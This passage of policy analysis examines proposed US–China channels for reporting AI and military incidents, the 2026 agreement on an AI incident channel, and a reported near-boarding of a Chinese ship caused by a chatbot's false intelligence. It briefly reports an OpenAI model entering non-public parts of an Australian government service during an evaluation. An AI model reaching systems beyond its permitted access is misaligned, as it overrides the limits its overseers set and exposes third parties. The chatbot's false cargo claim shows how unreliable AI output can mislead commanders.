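The strongest complaint is about expertise. In the US, the State Department would have support from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the government's main contact with AI companies, which tests their models before release. In China, the foreign ministry would work with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the lead AI regulator. Karson and Koh expect the regulator to pass a notice to technical staff without first sending it to political superiors. But these agencies know about advanced AI models and may know much less about naval drones.

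The political argument for civilian hosts is weaker. Karson and Koh concede that no US–China channel is immune to political shocks, but think that military institutions are especially exposed. Yet in August 2022, China cancelled three military dialogues and, in the same announcement, suspended five kinds of civilian cooperation, including climate talks and work against drug trafficking. China's foreign ministry, which they propose as a host, kept the American ambassador waiting in 2001.

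A civilian channel would also add a step. Neither the foreign ministry nor the internet regulator can order a PLA ship to hold off, so someone would have to pass the warning to the military and persuade it to act. The defence minister can't give that order either, but his ministry deals with the PLA every day.

Godek and Elmgren's plan has the opposite weakness. They argue that Washington and Beijing can sustain a dialogue when meetings are regular, the subject is narrow and both sides gain something. The MMCA has lasted since 1998 on those terms, but it was one of the dialogues China cancelled in 2022. A reporting procedure that depended on such meetings could stop working if the meetings were cancelled.

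The two plans are mostly compatible. Karson and Koh say their channel could sit within a standing dialogue or beside it, and it would need the definitions and procedures that Godek and Elmgren's dialogue is meant to produce. Both plans are provisional enough to allow the obvious division, which is to report stolen models and runaway software through the civilian channel and incidents involving drones and ships through the military ones.

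The proposals conflict over who should get the first message when a military craft malfunctions. The United States could send it through both channels, provided that both versions had the same content. Karson and Koh mention the US Nuclear Risk Reduction Center, which could help with this. Its director comes from the State Department, and its deputy is a senior military officer, traditionally from the Air Force. In an AI version of the center, they would give the deputy's job to someone from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Keeping a military officer there as well would connect the civilian channel directly to the Pentagon, and China would need a similar link to the PLA.

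Either plan would need capable staff. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* argues that leaders' approval produces "a channel rather than a process" unless agencies can evaluate models, set thresholds and authorise the next step. Karson and Koh acknowledge that both countries' domestic systems for reporting AI incidents are underdeveloped, but would start negotiating a channel anyway because that takes time. They would limit the channel to the two countries to keep it simple. The Institute for Security and Technology (2024), by contrast, promotes a crisis network called CATALINK for all the nuclear-armed states.

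### Which failures the remedies would fix

Freeman and McFarland take up Ruhl's suggestion of a text-only hotline, which would be easier to protect from damage in a conflict. It would suit the Chinese system, because officials could show a message to Party leaders before replying. The first US–Soviet hotline also carried text, to give leaders time to read carefully.

Text is especially useful for warnings, because the Americans mainly need to tell the PLA that a craft is out of control, which doesn't require a conversation. A defence minister can refuse a call, as Wei Fenghe did in 2023, but his staff could still read a written message. The DTL already allows a little text, since a request for a call has to state the reason. An American office could put the whole warning in the stated reason.

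The hotline Ruhl describes would also let the receiver acknowledge a message without formally replying. Freeman and McFarland think this would allow a junior official to offer some reassurance without committing the government. But some officials might be afraid to do even that, because they could be accused of foreign influence. An automatic receipt would protect them, but it would show only that the message had arrived. The Americans learned no more than that from the Chinese ship that took their underwater drone in 2016.

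Shared definitions would help with expertise and save some time. With an agreed list of incidents, officers would not have to argue about whether a drifting drone counts as a crisis, a question that determines whether the DTL's notice rule applies. Progress has been slow. Brookings' *Glossary of artificial intelligence terms* explains that the Brookings–Tsinghua teams chose to write two parallel glossaries, one American and one Chinese. Modern Diplomacy's *Preventing Blind Trust* (2025) reports that they had still not settled on a common one by October 2025. Definitions also can't establish what happened, so two officers who agree on what "accidental" means may still disagree about whether the drone's behaviour was an accident.

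Routine exchanges would keep the equipment working and let the staff get to know each other, so an urgent message would be less likely to sit unread. They wouldn't make China more willing to reply in a crisis, and Beijing could cancel regular meetings. Freeman and McFarland therefore favour channels too obscure to be worth cancelling. Their example is the quiet talks that American and Chinese officials held from the 1950s until Henry Kissinger's visit in 1971. Some of those talks were reportedly little more than shouting matches, but they are credited with lowering the risk of war at several points. A small technical group on AI incidents might survive in the same way if neither government drew attention to it.

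None of these remedies gives Beijing a reason to want to talk. Fortune reported that Chinese leaders see hotlines as a way for Americans to talk their way out of the consequences of a provocation. An American report that one of its drones had malfunctioned near China's coast would look very much like that. Karson and Koh argue that the arrangement will hold if both governments feel roughly equally at risk. China will also have faulty drones to explain, and the Jamestown Foundation finds that Beijing sees some value in hotlines for signalling its intentions and appearing responsible. These are reasons for China to send warnings, but they don't oblige it to believe American ones.

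Morris and Marcrum warned in 2022 that another hotline would give false hope of settling disputes faster, and advised Washington to change its expectations instead. Their warning applies to any proposal that needs a prompt Chinese reply, including most of Ruhl's and both plans from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy. It applies less to a one-way text or a signal from the craft, because a PLA officer could act on either before Beijing decided whether to answer.

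## The separate AI incident channel agreed in 2026 and a near-miss at sea

The US and Chinese governments were holding talks on AI while researchers were designing ways to report AI incidents. Diplomats began the talks in 2024, and finance and trade officials took over in 2026. In September 2026, the governments agreed to set up an AI incident channel separate from the military ones. A week earlier, CNN had reported that an AI error nearly led American forces to board a Chinese ship.

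### From Geneva to New York

At Woodside, Biden and Xi promised talks on AI, which officials held in Geneva on 14 May 2024. The American delegation came from the National Security Council and the State Department, and a foreign ministry official led the Chinese one. The Americans raised China's misuse of AI, and the Chinese complained about American technology restrictions. The two sides issued no joint statement. Officials later spoke of a second round, but none had taken place when Biden left office in January 2025.

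The subject came up again during Trump's state visit to Beijing, which Fudan University (2026) dates to 13–15 May 2026. Trump and Xi agreed there to start government-to-government talks on AI, according to the Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026). In July, Quartz (2026) cited a Reuters report that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent would lead the American side.

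The talks took place in New York on 20 September, as part of a round of trade negotiations. China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) lists Vice-Premier He Lifeng for China, and Bessent and Trade Representative Jamieson Greer for the United States. The article's only sentence on AI comes at the end. China's commerce ministry called the talks the first AI dialogue under the two countries' trade consultations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that Bessent concentrated on creating an incident channel. *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) notes that American officials announced the plan before the presidents met.

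Attaching the AI channel to the trade talks may protect it. None of the measures China announced in August 2022 involved trade, and both governments have money at stake in keeping the trade talks going. But either side could hold back the AI channel during a dispute over tariffs or chips. In the one small test so far, the US Commerce Department tightened restrictions on AI chips three days before the presidents met in Shenzhen on 19 November, and they still discussed AI.

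### What each government published

The White House released its *Fact Sheet* (2026) late on 25 September, Washington time, and the Chinese text followed the next day. Neither is a signed agreement; each government listed the summit's outcomes in its own words. The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) quotes the American list, and Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) gives the Chinese list in full.

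| | American text | Chinese text |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the talks | U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | China-U.S. AI Dialogue |
| Purpose | To exchange views on risks and benefits | The same |
| Next exchange | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
| Channel | For "SI incidents" | For "AI incidents" |

According to the White House, the presidents agreed to say "super intelligence", but the Chinese text still uses "AI". The difference probably doesn't matter. Trump prefers the new term because he thinks "artificial" makes intelligence sound fake. He doesn't use it only for very advanced systems, so the word alone wouldn't exclude the modest software in a stray drone.

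The two governments have therefore agreed to have a bilateral channel for incidents, but almost everything else is undecided. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported on 17 November that no public material identified who would staff it, which incidents would qualify or what should happen after an alert. The US Treasury and China's economic ministries are the obvious hosts, since they ran the talks, but neither government has confirmed this.

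Bessent has come closest to specifying which incidents warrant a warning and how quickly it should be sent. In a November speech to the National Committee on US-China Relations, he said either side should be able to warn the other promptly about serious AI incidents, according to Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026). Neither government has published a deadline for answering a warning or a requirement to acknowledge one. When the Defense Telephone Link (DTL) fails, it is usually because the other side doesn't answer.

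The word "serious" could cover a lot. In June 2026 an OpenAI model got into non-public parts of an Australian Medicare statistics service during an internal training and evaluation exercise. OpenAI reported no evidence that the model had reached individual patients' records. If the service had been Chinese, this would have been a natural case for the new channel, because a company's model had entered a foreign government's system without anybody ordering an attack. But Information Age reported in November that the Australian government did not hear about the breach until September, and if Washington learned of an incident three months late, it could not warn Beijing promptly.

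EconoTimes cites Christopher LaRoche's argument in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that without shared criteria and an agreed response, one side could mistake a technical failure for an attack. Kyle Chan of Brookings suggests that the two sides start by sharing limited, non-sensitive technical information. That would be easier to agree on, but the information may be too limited to reassure either side in an emergency.

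It is also unclear whether the channel covers military systems, since neither text includes or excludes them. The negotiators seem mainly to have had companies' models in mind, since they were trade officials and Bessent speaks of incidents involving each country's "models". The Chinese text also covers the armed forces separately, in a closing paragraph on the promised crisis communication memorandum and the search for missing American servicemembers' remains. But armed forces use companies' models too, so it will not always be possible to separate civilian from military incidents.

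### November, and the statements on human control

It isn't clear whether the exchange due in November took place. The Korea Times suggested the White House might mean the presidents' meeting in Shenzhen. If so, the exchange took place but produced little in public beyond an agreement on "minimum guardrails" (BigGo Finance, *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit*, 2026). If the governments meant a separate session of officials, they had announced no date for it by 17 November. Three days later, Bessent described the results of the trip in an interview, but the Reuters account of it mentioned neither such a session nor the incident channel.

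Bessent described the agreement on human control in three ways. He told CNBC that the presidents had agreed "humans should always be involved in any military decisions" that AI makes. He then said that AI should not be autonomous "for major military actions", and later that no "major military operation" should begin without a human, AsiaOne reported. The first version would cover a drone deciding to fire at an incoming missile, but the other two might not. Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, points out that neither side has explained how the agreement will work.

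In Shenzhen, Xi called more generally for the two countries to address AI's security risks and keep the technology under human control, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). *‘Always under human control’* (Stan, 2026) reports that China's account of the September talks already included that phrase, so this was not a new concession. Trump told the Shenzhen meeting that he opposed global rules on AI.

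The statement that Biden and Xi made in Lima, Peru, in November 2024 was narrower and firmer. According to the White House, they affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Bessent's version extends to conventional forces but only requires humans to be "involved", which could mean an officer approving whatever the software recommends. The 2024 commitment was also in writing, whereas Voice of America reported that the Shenzhen commitment did not appear in any written statement released after the talks.

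### The ship in the Middle East

CNN reported on 18 September 2026 that an AI error had nearly led the United States to intercept a Chinese ship, even though people were involved throughout. The episode happened that spring, while the United States was at war with Iran, according to Slashdot's *Fake AI Intelligence Almost Made the US Military Start a War* (2026). CNN's story relies on four unnamed people familiar with the episode. *AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports* (Schuler, 2026) gives a detailed account.

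An analyst at US Special Operations Command asked an AI chatbot about intelligence related to a Chinese ship's manifest. The chatbot combined public information with classified signals intelligence (intercepted communications or other electronic signals) and concluded that the ship was carrying components for a nuclear weapons programme. The analyst used AI again to write this up in the usual format, so the report looked like any other as it circulated within the military.

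Commanders believed the chatbot's report about the ship's cargo. Military aircraft were already in the air, and two of CNN's sources said that armed personnel were preparing to board. Officials then looked more closely at the intelligence, found that the chatbot had misidentified the cargo, and stopped the operation. One source called the report "entirely false" and said the episode had "almost started a war". The ship continued its voyage, according to The Maritime Executive's *AI Mistake Nearly Led U.S. Military to Board a Chinese Ship*. CNN could not determine what the ship was carrying.

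No official has confirmed any of this in the published accounts. The Pentagon and Special Operations Command Pacific did not respond to CNN, and US Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, did not immediately respond, according to The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026). The account has four sources, but all are anonymous, and the other outlets repeated CNN's reporting without checking it independently. The sources also said similar errors had happened before.

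None of these accounts mentions contact with China during or after the operation, or links the episode to the AI incident channel. The timing is suggestive because CNN published its report two days before the New York talks, but Reuters had already reported plans for those talks in July. American negotiators could have known about the near-miss months before the public did, but no source reports that they did or that it influenced them.

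### A hypothetical: the boarding goes ahead

The rest of this section is hypothetical. Suppose nobody rechecked the report in time and an American team landed on the ship. Suppose too that the AI incident channel was already working, which it was not in the spring of 2026. Three hours into the six-hour search, an analyst in the United States discovers the error.

| Time | What somebody needs to communicate | Line |
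|---|---|---|
| Aircraft take off | The Americans want surprise and probably tell Beijing nothing | None |
| Team lands | The search is limited, and nearby Chinese forces should keep clear | Ship-to-ship radio; the DTL or the presidents' hotline |
| Hour 3: error found | The boarding was a mistake and the team is leaving | The same lines, immediately |
| Following days | What the AI system got wrong and whether the fault could recur | The AI incident channel |

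Beijing would probably make the first call. The ship's captain would alert the owners, who would alert the Chinese government, and the foreign ministry would demand an explanation from the American embassy. China's defence ministry could also request a call on the DTL.

On the American side, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth would try to reach Admiral Dong Jun on the same line. Calls between theater commanders would be less useful than in the South China Sea, because the boarding would be in Central Command's region. The PLA's theater commands cover areas around China, so the American commander would have no obvious counterpart. Trump might therefore have to call Xi on the Beijing–Washington hotline, especially as Dong cannot order Chinese forces to hold back.

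A routine DTL call requires 48 hours' notice, so the conversation would take place almost two days after the Americans had left. A cargo ship travelling at 13 knots would have covered more than 600 nautical miles in that time. The crisis exception removes the notice requirement, but China would still have 24 hours to reply, four times as long as the whole search. Facts in the written request might reach China sooner.

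For the first three hours, though, that information would be wrong. Washington would defend the boarding because it would still believe that the ship was carrying nuclear components. Nobody would think to use the AI incident channel, because nobody would yet know that AI was involved. A false intelligence report looks normal until somebody checks it, whereas the owner of a drifting drone can see that the craft isn't where it should be.

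Once the analyst found the error, the most urgent message would be that the team was leaving, and it should go over a military line. The officer receiving it would need to know that no second ship was about to be boarded and that the aircraft overhead were leaving too, but not about the chatbot.

The AI incident channel would be used later, when Beijing asked why it should believe that the boarding was an accident. Technical staff could explain what kind of system the analyst had used, how it had misidentified the cargo and whether other reports had relied on it. This assumes that the two governments agree to use the channel for incidents involving military users. If they don't, the explanation would also have to go through defence officials, who may have no staff qualified to assess it.

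The admissions would be awkward for both sides. Washington would have to say that armed Americans had boarded a Chinese ship because of a chatbot's mistake, and that commanders had acted on the report before anyone checked it properly. To prove this, it might have to show the Chinese some of the signals intelligence the chatbot had used, which would reveal what the United States could intercept. Beijing would come under pressure to say what the ship was carrying and where it was going, which could be embarrassing in wartime even if the cargo had nothing to do with nuclear weapons. It would also have to decide whether to accept that the boarding was a mistake, probably after publicly condemning it as a provocation.

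In the real case, Washington caught the error in time. It would have had little reason to report the near-miss on any channel, because nobody had boarded the ship and Beijing may not have known of the plan to board it.
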